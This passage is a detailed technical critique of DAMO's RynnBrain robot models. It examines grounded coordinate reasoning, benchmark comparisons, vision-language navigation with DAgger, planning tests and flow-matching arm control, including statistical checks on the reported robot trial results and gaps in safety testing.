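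The rewards also don't score the coordinates in the reasoning. Suppose the model marks a lamp as the pillow in answer A but still ends with the best point, while in answer B it marks the pillow correctly but ends with a slightly worse point. Answer A gets the larger advantage. Because that advantage applies to everything the model wrote in the answer, training makes the wrong box more likely too. Training favors correct boxes only to the extent that they tend to lead to better final answers.

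### How much CoP adds

Dang and colleagues report that RynnBrain-CoP-8B averaged 73.8 on the three tasks, compared with 65.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and 41.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering. They conclude that mixing reasoning with coordinates is "more data-efficient and hallucination-resistant" than reasoning in text alone.

Neither of those models shares CoP's earlier training, so it is more informative to compare CoP with plain RynnBrain-8B, the model it started from. The table also includes RynnBrain 1.1-9B, for which Li and colleagues describe no separate CoP training.

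| Task | RynnBrain-8B | RynnBrain-CoP-8B | RynnBrain 1.1-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordance | 90.4 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Area | 56.2 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Trajectory | 64.5 | 71.2 | 70.0 |
| Average | 70.4 | 73.8 | 73.4 |

CoP does not improve the score for affordance points, but it raises the score for areas by 3.4 points and for trajectories by 6.7. In their introduction, Dang and colleagues put the improvement at about 7% on complex tasks such as trajectory prediction, which is a fairer description than the headline comparison.

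Even these gains may not come from the coordinates in the reasoning. CoP also had more training on the same three tasks, learned from a much larger model's drafts, and was trained with rewards close to the test's scoring rules. Reinforcement learning that rewarded direct answers without any reasoning might have produced much of the same improvement.

RynnBrain 1.1-9B was built differently and gets almost the same scores. It isn't a clean control either, because it has a newer base model and more trajectory data. Its training includes DAMO's own reasoning examples, and Qwen3.5 had already learned to reason with coordinates, so RynnBrain 1.1 may do so without a separate CoP stage.

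The scores may also be approaching the limit of the test. RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B averages 73.9 on the same tasks, only half a point more than the 9B. People can move a kettle along several sensible paths, and a model that picks a different one from the annotator loses points. Scoring a second human annotator on the same tasks would give a better idea of how much higher a model could score.

### Why the headline gap is so wide

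The comparison with CoP used the other models' thinking modes, and most of them scored lower than in DAMO's main evaluation. The averages below cover the same three tasks.

| Model | CoP comparison | Main evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| RoboBrain 2.0-32B | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| RoboBrain 2.0-7B | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 50.0 | 59.4 |
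| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.3 | 58.8 |

CoP's lead over Gemini 3 Pro shrinks from 8.7 points to 0.6 if we use Gemini's score from the main evaluation. Gemini then scores higher than CoP on areas (61.5) and trajectories (72.0). GPT-5.2 has identical scores on all three tasks in both evaluations, so DAMO probably reused one set of results.

The CoP stage accounts for only about a tenth of the 32.5-point lead over Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. That model scores 17.5 points below the non-thinking Qwen3-VL-8B, plain RynnBrain-8B scores 11.6 points above the non-thinking version, and CoP adds the remaining 3.4.

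Comparing reasoning models with one another is reasonable, but someone choosing a model for a robot would use whichever mode works best. Unusable answers may also partly explain Qwen's lower scores in thinking mode. Its affordance and area scores are both 32% lower than those of the non-thinking version, and its trajectory score is 26% lower. If it located things equally well but gave no readable answer, or an invalid frame, about three times in ten, its scores would fall by about this much. The 30B-A3B model fits this pattern less well, since its area score rises slightly in thinking mode.

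### Do models use the coordinates they write?

A model can write a correct box without using it to reach its answer. To measure how much the answer depends on the coordinates, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, replaced each coordinate with a random one as soon as the model wrote it. They also cleared the stored keys and values, so that the model generated everything afterwards from the random coordinate. Changing the coordinates only at the end would leave in place any conclusions the model had already drawn from them, such as "the cup is left of the plate".

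The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two open models and two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B that the researchers trained. MultihopSpatial tests spatial reasoning, V* tests the perception of fine detail, and CountQA tests counting.

| Model | MultihopSpatial | V* | CountQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVGR-7B, after reinforcement learning | −0.17 | −0.08 | −3.19 |
| iVGR-8B | −0.93 | −0.99 | −2.64 |
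| Own model, coordinates after each object | −1.64 | −2.36 | −0.23 |
| Own model, "let's look at" before coordinates | −3.63 | −4.16 | −3.88 |

The open models hardly used their coordinates except for counting. A model's answers also depended less on the coordinates when it only added them after an object's name, as RynnBrain-CoP does, than when it wrote an instruction to look at the position.

Yan and colleagues also ran the comparison that DAMO's report lacks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, the model RynnBrain-8B started from, on 6,368 reasoning examples, once with coordinates and once with text only. Coordinates raised the CountQA score from 29.1% to 32.7%, but made no significant difference on any of six spatial tests or three tests of fine perception. After reinforcement learning, the counting gains remained, but the model with coordinates did significantly worse on three of the spatial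 tests.

Dang and colleagues say counting is a strength of CoP, but they report CoP scores only for affordances, areas and trajectories. They give none for counting, the task on which the outside evidence is most favourable.

These findings may not transfer fully to RynnBrain-CoP. Most of the tests ask for an option or a number, whereas CoP's final answer is a position, so an earlier box can help narrow down where to point. In a video, the model can also choose a frame while reasoning, before it answers. But if this improved its choice of frames, the affordance score should have risen too, unless the model already chose nearly all of those frames correctly.

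Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, found a similar weakness in models that zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. Replacing the enlarged crops with crops from the wrong place hardly changed the accuracy of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, while inserting mistakes into the written reasoning changed it much more. They attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewards a model for zooming in, even on the wrong thing. RynnBrain-CoP's published rewards give no credit for including coordinates in the reasoning, whether or not they are correct.

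It also matters whether each reasoning step matches the image. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that correct answers can follow from steps that don't, and wrong answers from steps that do. A correct box around the pillow in CoP's reasoning can therefore help diagnose a mistake, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will grip the right place.

### Things that are hard to describe

Yan and colleagues think coordinates are most useful when a model has to keep track of something it can't easily name. They tested this with three artificial tasks: following a tangled wire, counting identical shapes, and following arrows between blobs. On the wire task, a Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason with coordinates scored 69.3, compared with 24.4 for one trained to reason in words. When they added text labels to the pictures, reasoning in words did better on all three tasks.

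They found the same advantage on a harder test with scattered piles of toy bricks, where a model has to find, for example, the two stacks with the same design. After training on similar pictures, Qwen3.5-9B scored 82.9 with coordinates and 61.2 with words.

The phrase "on the far left" is enough to identify the pillow. Coordinates should help more on a desk with a dozen similar pens, where the model has to remember which ones it has already considered. DAMO could judge CoP's value better by separately scoring questions whose targets are easy to identify in words and those whose targets aren't, because an overall average could hide a large gain on a small group of difficult scenes.

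### Rewarding the steps as well

DAMO could also reward the model for generating correct coordinates during its reasoning. It already has human-marked positions for the phrases in its fine-tuning examples, so a program could compare each box the model generates with the marked one.

*PointVG-R* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on finding the object that a hand is pointing at. GRPO rewards for the intermediate steps, including locating the hand, raised the share of predicted boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 by 4.4 percentage points, and the share with at least 0.7 by 5.9 points. Most of the gain at the looser thresholds came from the reward for locating the hand.

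Yan and colleagues also rewarded correct intermediate coordinates during reinforcement learning, but found no benefit on spatial questions. This may be because a model can often answer a multiple-choice question about a room without exact positions, whereas a hand's position directly constrains where the target can be. CoP's tasks are somewhat like the hand example, because the box around a pillow limits where the robot should grip it, so rewarding that box seems worth trying.

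### Imagined video instead of points

Coordinates can mark a cup and the place where it should go, but they can't show whether it will tip over on the way. In February, Dang and colleagues rejected reasoning with imagined pictures because they can contain things that aren't there. By November, another DAMO team was using generated video to reason.

*RynnUnify* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8B agent that can either answer a question directly or use a larger model to generate a video of what might happen next, then answer using the video. On DAMO's own test of questions about unseen outcomes, the agent scored 6.0 points higher on average than direct reasoning. *RxBrain*, another robot model, combines written plans with images of the expected results.

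The RynnUnify agent, like CoP, learned from feedback on its final answers, so a higher score doesn't show that the agent relies on an accurate video. A generated video can also be wrong in more ways than a box. A box refers to a frame the camera recorded, so a person can immediately check it against the picture.

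## Does it make robots work better?

In DAMO's tests, robots did better when their training started from RynnBrain than when the same training started from Qwen. In the largest comparison on real robots, a controller built on RynnBrain 1.1 completed 52 of 60 long tasks and one built on Qwen completed 36. RynnBrain also led to better navigation, though those tests were run in a simulator. DAMO has not published a planning comparison in which both models had the same training.

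### Finding the way through a building

RynnBrain-Nav follows written directions by choosing one of four actions (forward, left, right or stop) after each new camera picture. One test instruction is to go through a door, cross an overpass and wait on a white circular rug. DAMO trained the model on about 750,000 samples of simulated walks, then tested it on R2R-CE in 3D scans of real buildings it hadn't seen.

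A run succeeds if the robot stops within three metres of the goal, as *C²Nav* (2026), a paper on another navigation system, explains. "Oracle success" only requires the robot to enter that zone at some point. The table also includes SPL, which lowers the credit for a success if the robot took a detour. With *L* as the shortest route and *P* as the distance the robot covered, a successful run earns

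*L* / max(*P*, *L*)

and a failed run earns nothing. A robot that walks 12 metres to a goal 10 metres away gets 0.83. The results for SPAN-Nav come from *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) and the others from Dang and colleagues. RxR is a second test with longer, more detailed instructions.

| System | R2R success | R2R oracle success | R2R SPL | RxR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
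| StreamVLN | 56.9 | 64.2 | 51.9 | 52.9 |
| ETPNav | 57.0 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | 58.6 | 71.6 | 49.6 | 56.1 |
| SPAN-Nav | 66.3 | 75.3 | 59.3 | 69.7 |

RynnBrain-Nav's lead over the older systems on R2R is small. *GlanceNav* (2026) reports that the test has 1,839 routes, so the 1.7-point lead over StreamVLN is about 31 routes. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so this lead could be due to chance.

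Newer systems have done much better than RynnBrain-Nav. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* introduces StereoNav, which has only 3 billion parameters and uses ordinary colour images from the robot's viewpoint. It beat SPAN-Nav on R2R, even though SPAN-Nav has richer visual input, and reached 67.5% on RxR, 11 points above RynnBrain-Nav.

RynnBrain-Nav's main weakness is stopping in the right place. It entered the goal zone on about 1,317 routes but ended there on 1,078, a failure rate of 18%, compared with 11% for StreamVLN. Dang and colleagues conclude that their model finds its way well but lacks precision at the end.

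Part of the gap may come from wandering, since a robot that walks further passes near more places, including the goal. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs. This is 0.85 for RynnBrain-Nav and 0.91 for StreamVLN, so RynnBrain-Nav takes longer detours even when it succeeds. Counting how often it walks straight through the goal zone and how often it only crosses the edge would show how much of the problem is a failure to recognise the destination.

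The training data may also make stopping hard to learn. The navigation data that *GlanceNav* uses has 3.13 million actions in 30,815 runs, or about 100 per run, and only the last action in each run is "stop". If DAMO's data is similar, a model could predict 99% of the actions correctly without learning when it has arrived.

### What RynnBrain adds to navigation

To measure the effect of their pretraining, Dang and colleagues trained RynnBrain and Qwen3-VL models on the same navigation data. The 2B RynnBrain's success rate on R2R routes was 7.2 percentage points higher than the 2B Qwen3-VL's, and its SPL was 7.6 points higher. RynnBrain also did better at the two larger sizes.

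This is better evidence than most of the benchmark scores. Both models choose from the same four actions, so RynnBrain gets no advantage from knowing DAMO's tags or coordinate format. DAMO's list of pretraining data contains no navigation routes, so the 2B model must have learned something about rooms or first-person video that carried over to navigation. The 7.2-point gap is more than four standard errors, although the standard error doesn't account for chance variation from relying on a single training run.

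The 30B-A3B model did no better than the 8B, despite having over three times as many parameters. Dang and colleagues suggest that navigation may not make full use of the mixture-of-experts design, or that this model needs a different training method. The result is also consistent with the 30B-A3B's small number of active parameters. The 8B is the better option for a team choosing a navigation model.

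### Learning from its own mistakes

Much of RynnBrain-Nav's final score comes from a training method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. It fixes a weakness of learning by imitation, which is that the example routes show a robot that always goes the right way, never how to recover from a wrong turn. If the model makes a mistake on 1% of its moves, the chance of completing 100 moves without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In the other 63% of runs, the robot ends up somewhere the training didn't cover, where the model is more likely to make another mistake.

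In DAgger, the trained model navigates the routes itself. An expert, which in a simulator can be a route-planning program, gives the correct action for each place the model reaches, including places off the correct route. The developers add these examples to the original data, train the model again and repeat the process. If the model turns into a bathroom instead of the bedroom next door, the new data include the view of the bathroom and the turn that leads back out.

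DAMO's model started at 50.6% on R2R. The first round of DAgger raised this to 56.4% and the second to 58.5%, while the third added very little. A model that makes fewer mistakes produces fewer new examples of how to correct them. The remaining failures may have other causes, such as misreading the instruction or not recognising the goal.

The eight points from DAgger roughly match the 2B model's gain from DAMO's pretraining. Dang and colleagues compared RynnBrain with Qwen3-VL only before DAgger, so Qwen3-VL might have partly caught up after practising on its own mistakes. Running the same three rounds on both would show how much of RynnBrain's advantage remains.

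DAMO also ran RynnBrain-Nav in a real building, where it followed directions to a red fire hydrant and to vending machines. Dang and colleagues present these runs as examples and give no success rate. Li and colleagues report no navigation results for RynnBrain 1.1.

### Plans carried out by a person

Dang and colleagues also compared RynnBrain-Plan with Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B in the planning tests, where a person carried out the steps with a hand-held gripper.

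RynnBrain-Plan-30B-A3B did better than Gemini and Qwen3-VL on almost every test. On the hardest version of tidying a desk, it completed 75% of the subtasks, while the other two completed almost none. On the hardest version of clearing a table, RynnBrain-Plan scored 100%, Gemini about 60% and Qwen3-VL under 10%. Gemini was ahead only on the middle level of handing out tableware.

RynnBrain-Plan had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task except clearing a table. Dang and colleagues don't say that Gemini or Qwen3-VL received any of this training. In their later test of arm control, they describe how they trained the competing models and label them "Finetuned", but in the planning test they do neither. Gemini and Qwen3-VL therefore probably worked from the prompt alone. If so, the comparison shows how well the finished planner works, but not how much of its performance comes from the base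 model and how much from the demonstrations.

In DAMO's test without dialogue history, RynnBrain-Plan also scored zero on the hardest desk, which suggests that the demonstrations matter a great deal. RynnBrain's pretraining was not enough by itself, even with some training on the task. For a fair comparison, Qwen3-VL-30B would need to be trained on the same 300 conversations. That should take little compute, since DAMO found that a few hundred samples were enough for its own model.

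Clearing a table is a better test because no model had trained on it. But the task was only partly new to RynnBrain-Plan, since the pens, pen holder, cups and rubbish on the table also appear in the desk task. A kitchen or laundry task with unfamiliar objects would be a clearer test of whether the planner can generalise.

Using a human hand also hides small errors in the coordinates. If the planner's point is a centimetre away from a pen, a person will still pick up the pen, but a robot arm may close its gripper on the table.

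Gemini 3 Pro is no longer the strongest competitor. *Inspect Robots* (October 2026) used five newer general models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to control robot arms through software tools. The tasks included sorting objects and putting the cap on a pen, which are similar to RynnBrain's tasks.

### From a point to a movement

RynnBrain-VLA turns each planned step, with its coordinates, into an "action chunk", a short series of movements.

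Writing these movements as text would take too long. The later version produces 32 steps at a time, and one of its robots needs 54 numbers per step, or 1,728 numbers in total. At 50 tokens per second, the limit estimated earlier for a 2B model on a robot's computer, generating them would take about 35 seconds even at one token per number.

DAMO uses flow matching instead, which produces all the numbers together. The controller starts with random numbers and improves them in several passes until they form a usable movement. In the common version of the method, training mixes a demonstrated action with random noise:

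*x* = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × action

Here τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the finished action. The model sees *x*, τ, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

*v* = action − noise

Suppose the gripper should move 4 centimetres to the right and the random starting value is −2. The correct *v* is the difference, 6. If the model takes ten passes, each adds a tenth of *v*, or 0.6. The value rises from −2 to −1.4, then −0.8, and eventually reaches 4. In practice, the model estimates *v* again on each pass, and it does this for every joint and every step in the chunk.

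Starting from noise also avoids the averaging problem from the two-pillow example. If people in the demonstrations reached around a cup on either side, some starting values lead to the left path and others to the right, instead of all leading to an average path that hits the cup.

DAMO added only three small layers to RynnBrain-2B for this. They convert the noisy actions and τ into input for the language model, and its output back into movements. The actions come last in the sequence, so the model can process the images and instruction once and reuse the stored results on every pass.

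### Thirty attempts to pick up an object

Dang and colleagues compared the February controller with Qwen3-VL, given the same added layers and training, and with π0.5, a general VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that DAMO also trained on its data. The robot had to pick up one particular object from a table holding several pieces of bread, several bowls, or a mixture of both. Each controller had ten attempts in each of the three settings.

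| Controller | Lifted any object | Touched the right object first | Lifted the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Qwen3-VL | 18 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| RynnBrain-VLA | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

RynnBrain succeeded in five more attempts than Qwen3-VL, a lead of 17 percentage points. The standard error is about 12 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to +40. If the two controllers were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 27% of experiments. RynnBrain's nine-attempt lead over π0.5 is more convincing, because equally good controllers would produce a gap at least that large in only about 3% of experiments.

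The middle column also conflicts with DAMO's explanation. Dang and colleagues attribute RynnBrain's advantage to its training in pointing, which they say made it better at locating objects. But Qwen3-VL reached for the right object every time, one more time than RynnBrain did. It failed when it tried to lift the object. Pointing practice might still have taught RynnBrain where on a bowl to grip, but the test doesn't measure that.

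Coordinates in the instruction seem to work, because both VLMs could use them to pick out one bowl among several after modest training. To find out how much they help, DAMO could train the same controller with a description such as "the bowl on the left" instead of the point and box.

DAMO also connected RynnBrain-Plan to RynnBrain-VLA and had them complete longer tasks on a Franka arm. It compared this system with one in which Gemini wrote plans in words and π0.5 carried them out. The Gemini and π0.5 system often took the wrong object when several looked alike. Dang and colleagues give no success rates for either system. The planner, plan format and controller all differed, so the examples can't establish which of them caused the difference in results.

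Success rates also fall quickly in long tasks. At 23 out of 30, the chance of picking up ten objects in a row is about 7%. If the planner detects each failure and allows one retry with the same odds, the chance rises to 57%. Detecting dropped objects may therefore help more than slightly improving the grip.

### One controller for different robots

For RynnBrain 1.1, DAMO wanted to train one controller on data from robots with different bodies, so Li and colleagues defined a list of 81 numbers that covers two arms, grippers, hands, a torso and a head. Each robot uses only the entries that fit its body.

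| Robot | Entries it uses from the shared list | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Astribot-S1, a two-armed robot with grippers | 14 for arm joints, 2 for grippers, 3 for the head, 4 for the torso | None |
| Tianji-Wuji, two arms with dexterous hands | 14 for arm joints, 40 for hands | None |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 14 for hands | 64 numbers for SONIC, a program that controls the whole body |

During training, a mask removes the unused entries from the loss. An Astribot example doesn't affect the 40 hand entries, but it trains the 14 arm entries that Tianji-Wuji also uses. The G1 shares less than it might seem from the table, because its arm movements go through SONIC instead of the common arm entries.

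The controller also plans ahead to avoid pauses. It predicts 32 steps but starts a new prediction after every five, while the robot is still moving. The steps the robot will take before the new prediction is ready stay fixed, and the old plan's influence fades over the steps after that. This lets the arm respond to new images without jerking when it switches plans. All of this runs on a workstation connected directly to the robot, using an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card.

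### Sixty longer tasks

The main test had three tasks with 20 attempts each. Astribot had to sprinkle petals from a container and pour wine into a glass, and Tianji-Wuji had to pick up spatulas. Each task had three to five stages, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed every stage. The Qwen-based controller had the same demonstrations, number of training steps and settings as RynnBrain-VLA. GR00T N1.7 is Nvidia's general VLA.

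| Controller | Petals | Wine | Spatulas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | 13 | 13 | 10 | 36 of 60 |
| π0.5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 39 of 60 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 44 of 60 |
| RynnBrain-VLA, one model per task | 17 | 16 | 19 | 52 of 60 |
| RynnBrain-VLA, one model for all tasks | 17 | 19 | 19 | 55 of 60 |

RynnBrain leads the Qwen-based controller by 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 42. If both were equally good, a gap this large would appear in only about two experiments in a thousand. This is the strongest evidence that DAMO's pretraining helps a real robot.

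The calculation treats all 60 attempts as independent, which makes the lead look more certain than it is. Each controller in this comparison was trained only once per task, so one unlucky training run could affect 20 attempts. More than half of the lead comes from the spatula task, where RynnBrain succeeded nine more times. Without that task, the score is 33 to 26 out of 40, a difference that could be chance. Training each controller several times with different random seeds would show whether the lead is real.

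In the spatula task, the Qwen-based controller's failed attempts mostly ended before it had completed a single stage. Li and colleagues report that it completed 33 of 60 stages (55%). Its ten successes account for 30 of those, which leaves only three completed stages across the ten failures, so at least seven failures included none. RynnBrain's advantage in this task was therefore mostly in getting started, perhaps with the first grasp, and there is little evidence that it was better at keeping track of a long task.

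The test also provides little evidence on whether RynnBrain's coordinates help the controller. In the input format Li and colleagues publish, the controller receives a plain sentence about pouring the wine, with no point, box or separate planner. RynnBrain's pretraining must therefore have helped by changing the model itself. The new data on contact points and 3D boxes may have contributed, but DAMO didn't test a controller built on a version of 1.1 trained without that data.

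RynnBrain's eight-attempt lead over GR00T N1.7 is less certain, at a little under two standard errors. It is still a good result, because GR00T and π0.5 had already been trained on large collections of robot movements, while RynnBrain had been trained mainly on images, video and text.

Training one model for all tasks added three successes, all in pouring wine, which could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that training data from one robot can improve performance on another with a different body. But the wine task runs on the same robot as the petal task, so the gain could have come from the extra practice on that robot. A third model, trained on both Astribot tasks and nothing from the other robots, would separate these explanations. The result does show that one model can handle both robots without an obvious loss in performance.

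In a test separate from the 60 attempts, the G1 humanoid pulled out a chair in 18 of 20 tries with RynnBrain-VLA and 15 of 20 with GR00T N1.7. Both used SONIC to control the body. Li and colleagues give no result for a Qwen-based controller on this task, so the test doesn't show what RynnBrain's pretraining contributes to a humanoid's performance.

### What the robot tests leave out

No test in either report has a person moving around the robot, although a household robot has to notice and stop if, for example, a child reaches for the same cup. Neither report measures how hard the robot grips or bumps into things, how close it comes to people or how quickly it reacts to them. Even if there had been no accidents in the 60 main attempts, the true accident rate could be as high as one in 20, so a safety test would need far more runs.

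DAMO changed the starting positions of objects between attempts, but the reports also don't describe any planned disturbances during an attempt, such as moving the glass while the robot was pouring or taking a spatula out of its hand. The controller updates its movements from new images, so it may cope with small changes. A test could introduce the same disturbance at the same stage for each controller and count how often each one recovers.

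Success rates from short, separate attempts don't show how a robot would do over a working day. At 52 successes in 60 attempts, a robot that did 50 such jobs a day would fail at six or seven. Some failures would only waste time, but a spilled glass or a blocked doorway could also spoil later jobs. It would be useful to know how many hours the robot runs before someone has to step in and how often it causes damage, but DAMO reports neither figure.

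DAMO has also not published a trial that combines navigation, planning and control. RynnBrain's design best fits a task that needs all three, such as remembering a pillow in another room, driving back and lifting it. Separately, RynnBrain-Nav can follow directions, the base model can find the pillow in an old frame and RynnBrain-VLA can pick things up.

Robots also need to refuse some instructions, and neither report tests this. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) measures how well robot models understand risks and respond to them. *Inspect Robots* gave six general models, not including RynnBrain, four unsafe instructions involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick, and counted how often they refused. The same test could be run on RynnBrain-Plan, where it matters most because RynnBrain-VLA only turns the planner's step into movement. *Inspect Robots* also used a separate program to keep every movement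 within the arms' operating limits, which prevents some dangerous movements even when the model accepts a bad instruction.
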